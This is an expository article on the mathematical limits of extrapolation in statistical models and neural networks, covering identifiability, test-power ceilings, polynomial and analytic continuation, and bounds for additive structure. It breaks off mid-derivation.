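# Mathematical Constraints on How Models Extrapolate, and Where Their Guarantees Stop

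## Why training data alone cannot fix a model's extrapolation

In statistics and machine learning, extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of the data used to build a model. A forecaster extrapolates by extending a trend line into next year, and an engineer does so by using test results to predict how a steel part will behave under a heavier load than any tested. Neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, regularly receive inputs unlike their training examples. Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a network that predicts well only where it has training data may fail catastrophically in a new setting, and that high-stakes decisions increasingly depend on such networks.

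Many different functions match the same training examples but give different predictions beyond them, so something other than the data has to determine which function the model follows there. It might be a law of physics, a rule that the output never decreases, or an accident of how someone designed the software. Whatever it is, it constrains the model, and one can ask what can be proved from that constraint about predictions beyond the data.

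### Support, continuation and function class

Here, a model is a function that takes an input x and returns a prediction. The input may be one number or a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Training means choosing the function that best matches a set of examples, each pairing an input with a measured output. The *function class* is the set of functions the learning method can choose from. For a straight-line fit, the class contains every function of the form ax + b, and training picks a and b. A neural network's class contains a very wide range of curves.

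The *training support* is the set of inputs from which training examples can come. If a power company records electricity demand on days between −10 and 35 degrees, the support is that interval. (Where the support is a single interval, "training window" means the same thing.) Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the support, and a function's values there are its *continuation*. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation the same way and point out that mild assumptions such as smoothness make it feasible to estimate the true function inside the support, but that estimating it outside is impossible without a further assumption about how the function continues.

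A continuation is *identifiable* when the data on the support and the assumed function class together leave only one possibility. Two exact points determine a straight line everywhere, but infinitely many parabolas pass through the same two points. A larger function class fits more kinds of data but determines less beyond them. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this tradeoff for machine learning in general, noting that the flexibility that helps a method between data points produces arbitrary behavior where information is missing.

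### The sine and its look-alike

Take the function sin(x) on the window from −π to π. A Taylor polynomial is a sum of powers of x whose coefficients copy a given function near one point. For the sine near zero, the version that stops at the ninth power is

T(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

where 3! stands for 3 × 2 × 1, and so on. On the window nobody could tell the two curves apart by eye. Beyond it they soon have nothing to do with each other.

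| x | sin(x) | T(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000004 |
| π (edge of the window) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 4 | −0.757 | −0.662 | 0.095 |
| 5 | −0.959 | 0.090 | 1.05 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 | 796 |

Both functions are smooth and have short formulas, so a general preference for smooth or simple functions does not obviously favor either one. A modeler who expects cycles will choose the sine, while one who habitually fits polynomials will choose something like T. Stopping at a power higher than the ninth gives a polynomial that matches the sine more closely over a longer stretch but still eventually grows without bound. So for any window and any tolerance, some polynomial stays within that tolerance of the sine on the window and ends up arbitrarily far from it outside.

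Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) open *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* with this pair. They find that a network fits equally well inside the window whether it receives x or sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs, but that its error beyond π depends heavily on which it receives.

### What a test on the window can achieve

The table suggests that the two functions are hard to tell apart from inside the window, and Aguilar and colleagues prove how hard it is. Suppose the truth is one of two candidate functions, and a researcher who has complete formulas for both takes n measurements at inputs chosen at random from the window. Each measurement equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the candidates on the window, which is the square root of the average squared gap across inputs. A *test* is any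 procedure that takes the n measurements and names one candidate.

The result is that, for at least one of the two candidates, the test names it when it is the truth with probability at most

Φ(√n ε / (2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. So Φ(0) is 0.5, the success rate of a coin toss, and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The phrase "for at least one" matters. A procedure that always answers "sine" is right every time the sine is the truth and wrong every time the polynomial is. The theorem limits the worse of the two success rates.

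The formula is easiest to understand for a single measurement at a point where the two candidates differ by ε. The measurement equals one candidate's value plus noise, so the best rule picks the candidate whose value is closer, and it is correct with probability Φ(ε/(2σ)). Averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n, which is why the bound contains √n. The full proof allows the gap between the candidates to vary from input to input. For fixed inputs, a classical theorem on choosing between two hypotheses gives the exact best achievable success rate in terms of the sum of the squared gaps. An inequality for averages then allows that sum to be replaced with its expected value, which is at most nε².

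With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, √n ε / (2σ) = 10 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the ceiling is Φ(0.5), or about 0.69. Even the best possible analysis of a hundred measurements therefore has at least a 31% chance of naming the wrong function in the worse of the two cases. The sine and its polynomial are even closer together, with a root-mean-square gap of 0.0016. The gap reaches 0.007 at the edges of the window, but the two nearly coincide over most of it. With the same n and σ, their ceiling is Φ(0.08), or 0.53. Raising it to 0.95 takes roughly 42,000 measurements.

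Cross-validation, a machine learning tool for choosing between models, is subject to the same ceiling. The researcher splits the examples into parts, trains each model on all parts but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been left out once. This catches models that have merely memorized their examples, but every part comes from the same window, so cross-validation is still a procedure that takes n measurements and picks a candidate. The ceiling also applies to comparing training errors and to setting aside a final test set from the window.

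However, with ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 measurements, the bound equals Φ(5), which is practically 1 and rules nothing out. The bound is informative only when noise obscures the gap between the candidates, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their own sine tests fall outside that regime. Cross-validation could have succeeded in every one of those tests, but it chose periodic features for the sine data in 244 of 300 trials and polynomials in the other 56. This result comes from one experimental setup and should carry less weight than the theorem.

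### Exact data, and data from just past the edge

Removing the noise solves only part of the problem. With σ = 0, if the sine and T are the only candidates, a researcher can tell them apart with one exact measurement at any point where they differ. But even noise-free data cannot separate functions that agree at every observed input. For example, if b is the right-hand edge of the window, no measurement inside the window can distinguish the constant function 0 from max(0, x − b), which is 0 up to b and then rises in a straight line. Ruling out functions with corners doesn't help, because the function that equals 0 up to b and e^(−1/(x−b)) afterwards has no corner or jump at b. Adding any multiple of this function to the sine gives another perfect match to the data.

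Measurements from just outside the window distinguish the candidates far better than additional ones inside. At x = 4, less than one unit past the edge, the sine and T differ by 0.095. By the same reasoning as before, 25 measurements there with σ = 0.1 identify the right function with probability Φ(5 × 0.095 / 0.2), about 0.99. A hundred measurements inside the window could not guarantee a probability above 0.53. Aguilar and colleagues also show that if the gap between two candidates grows by at least r for each unit past the edge, a strip of new data of width √3 ε/r is enough to guarantee that their typical gap on the strip is at least as large as on the whole window. In all 300 of their trials, selecting features by their error on a strip past the edge picked the periodic ones.

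Taking measurements outside the training support is good advice where it is practicable. But the new measurements extend the support, and beyond its new edge two functions can again fit all the data and disagree. Extra data can be enough to choose between functions that have already been proposed, but it cannot identify the correct continuation among all possible functions.

This result differs from the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. Those theorems average over every possible way of assigning outputs to inputs, and on that average no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs. The standard answer is that learning is possible because nearby inputs in real problems tend to have similar outputs. Aguilar and colleagues stress that this answer does not help here, because their bound needs only two smooth functions, and assuming more smoothness rules out neither. In their setting,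 new data past the edge of the training data distinguishes between the two functions, whereas it would not help if outputs were arbitrary.

### Where the support ends when inputs have many dimensions

For a single number x, it is easy to see where the window stops. It is less obvious for an image or a chemical compound, and two incompatible definitions of the boundary cause a good deal of confusion in the literature. The definition above uses the support. A common alternative uses the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Under this alternative, a prediction is interpolation if its input lies inside the hull and extrapolation otherwise.

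In high dimensions, almost no new inputs fall inside the hull of the training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, quote a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 11 trillion when d = 100. They also tested real images, using the 512 numbers by which a trained network represents each image. When they kept 10 of those numbers at random, about 90% or more of the test images in three standard collections lay within the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% or less. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason, which is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to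 its surface, so even a new example from the same source tends to fall outside the hull. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the term hyperpolation for those inputs outside the hull that differ from the training examples in a direction along which the examples never varied.

If nearly every successful prediction by an image classifier counts as extrapolation, the term doesn't help identify predictions at risk of failing. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do. From here on, extrapolation therefore means prediction outside the training support. A new photograph from the same source as the training photographs is inside the support, even if it is outside the hull. If the training inputs come only from the intervals 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, predicting at 1.5 is extrapolation, because 1.5 is outside the support even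 though it is inside the hull. The drawback of this definition is that the support is a property of the data's source and has to be inferred from a finite sample, which Pfister and Bühlmann describe as far from trivial with many input variables.

Experiments can appear to show extrapolation when most of their test cases resemble the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests in which a model had to predict properties of materials from a group missing from its training data, such as every compound that contains a given element. One network did very well on 85% of the missing-element tests in one large database. But when Li and colleagues examined how the materials were distributed, they found that most of the 700 tests involved materials in regions that the training data covered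 well. On the tests outside those regions, performance was poor, and more training data helped little or even made it worse.

### Where a justified assumption comes from

Someone hangs weights on a metal spring, with forces from 0 to 10 newtons, and finds that it stretches by 2 millimeters per newton. A straight line fits these measurements and predicts a stretch of 30 millimeters at 15 newtons, but countless bent curves fit them just as well and give different predictions.

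Most people would still answer 30 millimeters, and Hooke's law gives them a reason. It states that a spring's extension is proportional to the force within the spring's elastic range. The law restricts the function class to straight lines and the data fix the slope, so the continuation becomes identifiable. The law comes from centuries of experience with other springs and an understanding of how metal deforms, not from the measurements between 0 and 10 newtons. The elastic range also comes from outside those measurements, perhaps from the manufacturer's data sheet. If this spring's range ends at 12 newtons, the answer of 30 millimeters is wrong, even though the line fits the measurements perfectly.

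Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions used for extrapolation into three groups. One can assume that a formula with a few unknown numbers, such as a line, holds everywhere. One can assume that some property of the function, such as never decreasing or repeating at regular intervals, carries over from inside the support to outside. Or one can assume a mechanism, often causal or physical. The groups overlap in cases like Hooke's law, where a mechanism justifies the formula.

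Their own proposal assumes that a property of the function carries over outside the support, which requires less than assuming a formula. In its simplest version, the slope outside the support is never more extreme than the slopes seen inside. Between −π and π, the sine has slopes between −1 and 1, and its value at π is 0. Since 3π is a distance of 2π further on, the assumption puts the value there between −6.3 and 6.3, an interval that contains the true value, 0. If the true function had been the polynomial T, the data would have looked almost the same and produced almost the same interval, but the value at 3π would have been 796, far outside it.

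### What a guarantee covers, and how a model comes to obey it

Mathematical results about extrapolation provide two different kinds of guarantee, and confusing the two makes many of the results sound stronger than they are. A *guarantee of form* is a proof that the model's predictions have a stated property everywhere, for instance that the predicted extension never decreases as the force grows. A *guarantee of accuracy* is a proof that predictions outside the support are close to the truth. A model of the spring can have the first guarantee and still predict an extension of either 21 or 2,000 millimeters at 15 newtons.

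A mathematician can sometimes prove a guarantee of form without knowing anything about springs, because it concerns only the model. A guarantee of accuracy relates the model to the world, so it always needs an assumption about the world. Two recent papers make such assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves that, with high probability, the error over a region larger than the training support shrinks toward zero as noise-free examples accumulate. The proof requires the true function to be holomorphic, a very strong kind of smoothness, and the degree of smoothness limits how far the region can extend. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) starts from reference functions and assumes that, outside the window, the true function stays within a stated tolerance of each one. The method then moves a fitted model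 to the nearest function that respects all the tolerances. The proven error bounds hold if the tolerances are correct, which the data on the window cannot establish.

Constraints can be hard or soft. A *hard constraint* holds for every input because of how the model is built. If the model of the spring is e^a times the force, its slope is positive whatever value training gives to a, so the prediction never falls as the force rises. A *soft constraint* is a penalty during training. The modeler picks a list of forces, checks the slope at each, and adds to the training error wherever the slope is negative. Training then tends to remove violations at the listed forces, but violations can remain between and beyond them, so a soft constraint is not by itself a guarantee of form. Even a hard constraint may not match the real system, since a model built to be a straight line follows Hooke's law at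 15 newtons whether or not the spring does.

Two questions to ask about any proposed constraint are whether it can be written down mathematically and whether it can be checked. "The extension never decreases" can be written as a short formula, but "the model behaves sensibly on unfamiliar requests" has no agreed formula, so there is nothing to prove yet. Checking that a straight line never decreases only requires looking at the sign of its slope. A large network may have far too many cases to go through, and a search that finds no violation is weaker than a proof that none exists.

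No proof about the model can show that a constraint is true of the world, and the stronger of two constraints is often the one that fails. Past its elastic range, the spring stops obeying Hooke's law but keeps stretching as the force grows, until it breaks. The weaker rule that the extension never decreases as the force grows still holds at 15 newtons, but it implies only that the spring stretches by at least 20 millimeters.

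## Proofs for linear, polynomial and analytic functions

Hooke's law made the spring's extension at 15 newtons identifiable by restricting the function class to straight lines. But real measurements contain errors, so even when the true function is a straight line, the fitted line is slightly wrong, and its error grows with distance from the data. This growth is slow, and a short formula gives its exact rate. Exact data also determine how polynomials and the much broader class of analytic functions continue beyond the data, but small measurement errors can cause far larger extrapolation errors for these functions than for straight lines.

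### Straight lines

Suppose the true extension under a force x is a + bx, and each of n measurements has an independent random error of standard deviation σ. Least squares, the usual fitting method, gives the line that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the measured and predicted extensions. That line passes through (x̄, ȳ), the average force and average measured extension, so its prediction at a new force x₀ is ȳ plus the fitted slope times (x₀ − x̄).

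Both ȳ and the slope contain some error. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of ȳ is σ²/n. The variance of the slope is σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between each force and x̄, and the prediction multiplies the slope's error by x₀ − x̄. The two errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of the prediction is

σ²(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

If we take one measurement at each whole number of newtons from 0 to 10, with σ = 1 millimeter, then n = 11, x̄ = 5 and Sxx = 110.

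| Force (newtons) | Standard deviation of the predicted extension (mm) |
|---|---|
| 5 (middle of the data) | 0.30 |
| 10 (edge of the data) | 0.56 |
| 15 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 9.1 |

Far from the data, the standard deviation grows by about 0.095 millimeters per newton. Taking four times as many measurements at the same forces halves every number in the table. Spreading the measurements out also helps. With five at 0 newtons, one at 5 and five at 10, Sxx rises to 250 and the standard deviation at 15 newtons falls to 0.70. But this leaves only one measurement in the middle to test whether the relationship is straight, which the formula assumes and so cannot test.

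When a linear model has several inputs, they also have to vary independently in the data. Suppose the room was at 20 degrees when the tests began and warmed by one degree for every newton added. The rules "two millimeters per newton" and "one millimeter per newton plus one per degree above 20" would fit every measurement equally well. But for 15 newtons in a 20-degree room, the first predicts 30 millimeters and the second predicts 15. A single accurate test at a force and temperature outside this pattern would distinguish the two rules, but more tests within it would not.

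### Polynomials

A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, so exact values at n + 1 different points determine it everywhere. A modeler who knows an upper limit on the degree can therefore identify the continuation from enough exact values.

To see what errors do, rescale the window so that it runs from −1 to 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree n, written Tₙ (and unrelated to the Taylor polynomial T above), swings between −1 and 1 on the window. Outside, it grows at least as fast as any other polynomial of degree n that stays within those limits on the window. At a point ω > 1, its value is

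Tₙ(ω) = (ζⁿ + ζ⁻ⁿ)/2, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

The second term soon becomes negligible as n grows, so the value is about ζⁿ/2, and each extra degree multiplies the worst case by about ζ. We write ζ(ω) when its dependence on ω matters. It is 1.56 at ω = 1.1 and 2.62 at ω = 1.5.

| Degree | Largest possible value at 1.1 | Largest possible value at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 3.5 |
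| 5 | 4.65 | 61.5 |
| 10 | 42.2 | 7,560 |
| 20 | 3,560 | 114 million |

Two straight lines that agree to within 0.001 throughout the window differ by at most 0.0015 at 1.5. Two polynomials of degree 10 that agree equally well on the window can differ by 7.6 there. This worst case occurs when the difference between them has the shape of T₁₀. Random errors seldom have that shape, and averaging many measurements shrinks them, but any part of the error that does have it is multiplied by 7,560 at 1.5.

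Choosing the degree is therefore a compromise, because a polynomial of low degree may not be able to follow the true curve, and one of high degree may magnify tiny errors enormously.

### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if, around each point, it equals its Taylor series, which is the Taylor polynomial continued to ever higher powers. Polynomials, the sine and the exponential function are all analytic. The function that equals 0 up to b and e^(−1/(x−b)) afterwards is not analytic, because all its derivatives at b are 0. Its Taylor series there is therefore 0, but the function rises after b.

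An analytic function cannot change course in this way. Its exact values on any short interval determine all its derivatives at a point inside, and these give a Taylor series that may be valid beyond the interval. A second series centered near the edge of the first one's range extends the function further, and repeating this step is called analytic continuation. If two analytic functions agree exactly on an interval, they agree everywhere this process reaches. The continuation is therefore identifiable within a class far larger than the polynomials of any fixed degree, and the modeler doesn't need to know a formula.

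The result holds only if the function is known exactly. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if an analytic function is known on a piece of its domain only to within some error, however small, there is no limit on what its value could be at any point outside that piece. For example, the Chebyshev polynomials T₂₀ and T₃₀, each multiplied by one millionth, stay within a millionth of zero throughout the window, so someone measuring there to six decimal places could not distinguish either from the constant 0. At 1.5, the first equals 114 and the second about 1.7 million.

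A guarantee becomes possible with the extra assumption that the function's magnitude stays below a known limit in some region around the data. This region lies in the plane of complex numbers u + vi, where i² = −1. Analytic functions can also be evaluated at complex inputs, and one that is smooth on the number line can still grow without limit near a complex point. For example, 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at x = i, so its Taylor series around 0 diverges for every x beyond 1.

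Assuming a known bound on the function, Trefethen shows that d correct digits in the data determine αd correct digits at a point outside the data. The fraction α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the point and the region. Except in trivial cases, α is less than 1, so the error outside the data shrinks more slowly than the error in the data.

How much accuracy is lost depends on the shape of the region. If the data cover a disk of radius 1 and the function is bounded on a disk of radius 100, half the correct digits remain at radius 10. If the function is only known to be bounded along a strip that extends one unit to either side of the path, the number of correct digits falls exponentially with distance. At a distance of 2π, about 6.3, it has fallen by a factor of about 15,000, so getting three digits there requires starting with 45,000. Carrying out the chain of Taylor series described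 above reduces it even more, by a factor of about 26 million over the same distance. Trefethen thinks functions in applications are usually better behaved than in the strip case, since they tend to be analytic everywhere except at isolated points.

### The best extrapolation from inexact samples

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, study a practical version of the problem. They work out how accurately a function can be predicted at a point x just outside the interval from −1 to 1, given equally spaced samples from that interval, each off by at most ε.

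An ellipse in the complex plane, with foci at −1 and 1, describes the function's smoothness. The function must be analytic and bounded inside it. The ellipse's size, ρ, is the sum of its half-width and half-height, and it meets the number line at (ρ + 1/ρ)/2. The function 1/(1 + x²) is undefined at i, which limits the half-height to 1, so ρ is about 2.41 and the ellipse reaches 1.41 on the number line. No guarantee extends past that point, even though the function is still smooth there.

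Their method is to fit a polynomial by least squares, using a degree M far lower than the number of samples would allow. Leaving out constant factors and taking the function's limit to be 1, the error at x has two parts. Even with exact data, a polynomial of degree M misses the function by about (ζ(x)/ρ)ᴹ, which shrinks as M grows as long as x is inside the ellipse. Errors in the data contribute about ε ζ(x)ᴹ, which grows with M. The two are equal when ρᴹ = 1/ε, and the total error is then about

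ε^α, where α = 1 − log ζ(x) / log ρ

For 1/(1 + x²) with samples accurate to one part in a million, the best degree is about 15. At x = 1.1, α is 0.50 and the error is about 0.001, so the prediction keeps about three of the samples' six digits of accuracy. At x = 1.3, α is 0.14 and the error is about 0.14, which is more than a third of the function's value of 0.37, so the prediction is nearly worthless.

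Demanet and Townsend also prove that no other procedure can do essentially better in the worst case, whether it uses polynomials, rational functions or anything else. Some function in the class stays within ε of zero on the window and grows outside it at the same rate as their error bound, and a method given only the samples cannot distinguish that function from the constant 0. Once there are enough samples, about 1,000 in this example, adding more does not help if the errors have a fixed size and can be arranged in the worst possible way. Independent random errors average out, so the prediction converges to the truth as the number of samples grows, though the polynomial's degree can rise only with the logarithm of that number.

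### Many inputs and large shifts

Machine learning theorists usually treat a change of inputs differently, using an additive bound. The model's error on test inputs is at most its error on inputs like the training data plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. These bounds apply widely because they need only mild assumptions, mainly that neither the true function nor the model changes too steeply.

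Adcock and colleagues object that such bounds are meaningful only for small shifts. If the training inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the test inputs fill one with sides of length 1 + δ, the distance grows in proportion to δ√d. More training data can reduce the error inside the smaller cube to zero, but it doesn't change the penalty.

Their alternative is a multiplicative bound. For a given function class, Δ is the largest possible ratio of two functions' maximum difference in the test region to their root-mean-square difference in the training region. If the class contains a function close to the truth in both regions, the model's error in the test region is at most about Δ times its error in the training region, plus a small term for that function's inaccuracy. More training data now reduces the bound, provided Δ does not grow faster than the training-region error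 shrinks. For polynomials of degree n in one variable, Δ is at most nζ(ω)ⁿ, which is again Chebyshev growth.

The theorem covers functions of many inputs, even infinitely many. Each input is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 in training and can range from −ω to ω in testing. The bound holds at every point in the test region, so it does not depend on how the test inputs are distributed there.

The true function must be holomorphic, which means analytic for complex inputs. Each input i has a weight bᵢ and an ellipse that extends a distance tᵢ beyond 1 on the number line. The function must be holomorphic, and never exceed 1 in size, for every combination of ellipses where the sum of bᵢtᵢ is at most H. A small weight allows a wider ellipse, which means the function is very smooth in that input. The weights have to fall quickly along the list, so the function must be smoother in later inputs than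 in earlier ones.

How quickly they fall determines a number p between 0 and 1. If the prices are in decreasing order, the sum of all the bᵢᵖ has to be finite. With S for the sum of the prices themselves, the condition that links smoothness to the size of the test region is

S × (ζ(ω)^(2/p − 1) − 1) < H

If the condition holds, then with high probability the error throughout the test region is at most a constant times (m/log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) for m noise-free training examples. Ignoring logarithms, the bound scales as m^(1 − 1/p). A smaller p makes the bound shrink faster as m grows, but it also makes the condition harder to meet.

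When ω = 1.1 and p = 1/2, the test region extends 0.1 past each edge and the error shrinks roughly like 1/m. The exponent 2/p − 1 is 3, and ζ(1.1)³ is 3.78, so the budget must exceed 2.78 times the sum of the prices. Applying that whole budget to any one input widens its ellipse to at least 3.78 on the number line. So to extrapolate to 1.1 at this rate, the function must continue smoothly to 3.78 or further in every direction. A budget of ten times the sum of the prices enlarges the test region only to ω = 1.34.

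With natural logarithms, log⁴ m is larger than m for every m from 5 up to about 5,500, and the theorem does not give a value for the constant in front. The theorem therefore describes how the error falls for very large datasets, and nobody could use it to certify a particular prediction from a thousand examples.

Adcock and colleagues also allow the test range to differ between inputs and to widen without limit along the list. If the weights fall like 1/i³ and are small enough overall, and input i ranges up to √i, the error shrinks at a rate close to m^(−0.75), compared with m^(−2) inside the training region.

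### The "blessing of high dimensionality"

When every input has the same range, the error falls at the same rate inside and outside the training region as more data come in, with exponent 1 − 1/p. Extrapolating still requires a smoother function and a larger constant. Adcock and colleagues call the matching rate a "blessing of high dimensionality" and show that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

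Extrapolation is harder for functions of one variable. As the degree of the polynomial rises, the error shrinks exponentially both inside the window and just outside it, but outside, the amplification of data errors also grows exponentially. If a modeler tolerates amplification by a factor of at most A, the error for 1/(1 + x²) at x = 1.1 shrinks only about as fast as 1/A, much more slowly than the exponential rate inside the window.

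With infinitely many inputs, the error inside the training region already falls at the slower kind of rate, so extrapolation worsens the rate less. Adding inputs does not make a given function easier to extrapolate, though the name could suggest that it does. The result also fails if the function is as rough in the later inputs as in the early ones.

The theorem is also subject to the instability that Trefethen describes. Its noise term is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, divided by log² m. If every measurement is off by up to χ, this term eventually grows with the number of measurements. When it is balanced against the rest of the bound for p = 1/2, the best guaranteed error is proportional to χ^(2/3), so data accurate to one part in a million yield predictions accurate to about one in ten thousand, up to a constant. The errors may be adversarial, but the theory is meant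 for errors that are small in total, as in computer simulations. Adcock and colleagues leave ordinary statistical noise, which does not shrink, to future work.

### Experiments with polynomials, wings and fluids

Their experiments suggest that the condition on ω is stricter than it needs to be. One test function, a product of 32 simple fractions, one for each input, is holomorphic for every ω below 3. Its budget is only about 1.24 times the sum of the prices, so the theory predicts an error that falls like m^(−0.41) at ω = 1.1 and does not guarantee convergence from ω = 1.343 onwards. A polynomial fit still converged at ω = 1.6 and 1.8. It also converged when the range of input i grew like i^0.8, which let the last input reach 16 times its training range.

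This fit came from an algorithm that adds polynomial terms step by step and has no proof. The method in the theorem would have to solve a separate least-squares problem for every candidate set of terms, which is generally impractical. So the experiments do not test that method, and convergence for one chosen function does not show that the condition could be relaxed for the whole class.

The team also trained ordinary neural networks, with 15 hidden layers of 150 units each, on formulas from a standard library of physical models. One formula gives the weight of an aircraft wing from ten design variables. With each variable's training range rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the formula stays holomorphic out to 7 for the first variable but only to 2.1 for the fifth. The last variable has no such limit, so the team used 10. The test ranges extended a fraction θ of the way from the training range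 to these limits. At θ = 0.5, for instance, the first variable would run from −4 to 4. The team used training sets of 10 to 1,280 examples, with 30 repetitions for each size. For every θ tried, the test error fell as a power of m, though more slowly than the error on the training range. The squared error was also far below the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, so an additive bound would have been much too pessimistic.

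In two smaller examples, the error fell more slowly with added data when the model extrapolated. For a formula describing an electrical circuit, the error fell like m^(−0.4) on the training range and like m^(−0.19) at ω = 1.3. Halving the error took nearly 6 times as much data on the training range and nearly 40 times as much at ω = 1.3. For a formula describing a piston, the exponent dropped from 0.44 on the training range to 0.21 at ω = 1.4. In the theorem, by contrast, the exponent stays the same for a fixed p, although a larger ω can require a larger p.

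The same mathematics extends to operators, which take a whole function as input and return another. Here the coordinates are the sizes of the waves or other patterns that make up the input function, ordered from coarse to fine. A rougher input has larger amounts of the fine patterns, so those coordinates fall outside the range seen in training. Adcock and colleagues tested this on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Their network, a Fourier neural operator, received the initial swirling of a two-dimensional fluid on a 64 × 64 grid and predicted the swirling at 50 later times. A parameter α controlled the smoothness of the starting states. They trained with α = 2.5 and tested on lower, rougher values, using 150 to 4,800 training examples and 200 test cases. For every α, the error fell as a power of the number of training examples, m, but it fell more slowly the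 closer α was to 1. The squared errors were again well below the Wasserstein distances.

These results are encouraging for smooth physical problems. But the largest training set was 128 times the size of the smallest for the wing-weight data and 32 times for the fluid data, and a steady decline in error over such a range does not prove that the error eventually reaches zero. The fluid's starting states also came from an unbounded bell-shaped distribution, while the theorem requires a bounded one.

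### What the theorem covers for neural networks

Adcock and colleagues prove a version of their result for neural networks, with nearly the same error bound. It applies to a family of networks that they construct from tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The hidden-layer weights can take only certain discrete values, which make the network approximate a polynomial very closely, and only the last-layer weights are free. The family also depends on ω, so its builder must know in advance how far the test inputs will extend. Because the networks approximate polynomials, they extrapolate no better than polynomials do.

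The theorem applies to any network that exactly minimizes the squared training error within this family. The proof in the supplement also covers networks that come close to the minimum, with an extra error that depends on how close they come. It does not cover the usual way of training, in which an algorithm gradually adjusts all the weights of a standard network.

The proof fails without the restriction on the hidden weights. A network with a single hidden unit can compute the function (1 + tanh(50(x − 1.2)))/2, which is analytic, is at most about 0.000000002 on the window from −1 to 1, and is almost exactly 1 at 1.4. Adding this function to a trained network barely changes the training error but shifts the prediction at 1.4 by about 1. Replacing 50 with a larger number can make the effect on the window arbitrarily small. For tanh networks with unrestricted weights, the ratio Δ therefore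 has no upper limit, and the multiplicative bound guarantees nothing.

A proof for ordinary networks would have to show that the training algorithm avoids such functions. The wing-weight and fluid experiments suggest that it often does near the edge of the data when the true function is smooth, even though the networks there were not given ω. Adcock and colleagues list standard architectures and models that are not given the test region as open problems.

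## Proofs that rest on structure: separate effects, several environments and noise in the inputs

Smoothness supports accurate predictions mainly near the edge of the data. To go further, a modeler needs to know something about how the system works. A chemist may have reason to think that two drugs act separately, and a doctor may know that a disease looks the same in every hospital even though the scanners differ. Such knowledge can guarantee accuracy on inputs unlike any in the training data. Each guarantee below fails if its assumption is even slightly wrong in a particular way, and the training data often cannot reveal the mistake.

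### Additive effects

A function is additive if each input contributes its own amount to the output:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

The separate functions can have any shape. Suppose an additive function f has f(1,1) = 3, f(1,2) = 5 and f(2,1) = 4. Raising the second input from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the output when the first input is 1, so it must also add 2 when the first input is 2. The unseen value f(2,2) is therefore 4 + 2 = 6.

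This kind of extrapolation is far more stable than continuing a polynomial of high degree. The prediction equals f(1,2) + f(2,1) − f(1,1), so if each measurement is off by at most ε, the prediction is off by at most 3ε. With d inputs, and measurements that change one input at a time from a baseline, the largest possible error is (2d − 1)ε. But additivity only determines f at new combinations of input values that have each been measured. It doesn't determine f(3,1), because no measurement has the first input at 3.

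The measurements also have to separate the two effects, as with the spring in the warming room. If we know only that f(1,1) = 3 and f(2,2) = 6, then f(1,2) could be anything.

Dong and Ma (2022) prove a general version in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*. They assume that each input's own distribution stays about the same between training and testing, though the joint distribution may change a great deal. Additive models extrapolate to the new combinations of inputs if the covariance matrix of the training inputs is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no input is close to a weighted sum of the others.

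A short calculation for two inputs shows why these conditions matter. Let h be the difference between the fitted model and the truth. Both are additive, so h = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂), and we can ignore any constant offset and let each part average zero. Write a² and b² for the average squares of h₁ and h₂. These are the same in training and testing, because each input's own distribution has not changed. The average squared error in testing is at most 2(a² + b²), which occurs when the two parts always reinforce each other. In training, the two parts might partly cancel and so hide the error. If the inputs follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, a classical result limits the cancellation, and the average squared error in training is at least (1 − |ρ|)(a² + b²). Dividing one by the other gives

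squared error in testing ≤ 2/(1 − |ρ|) × squared error in training

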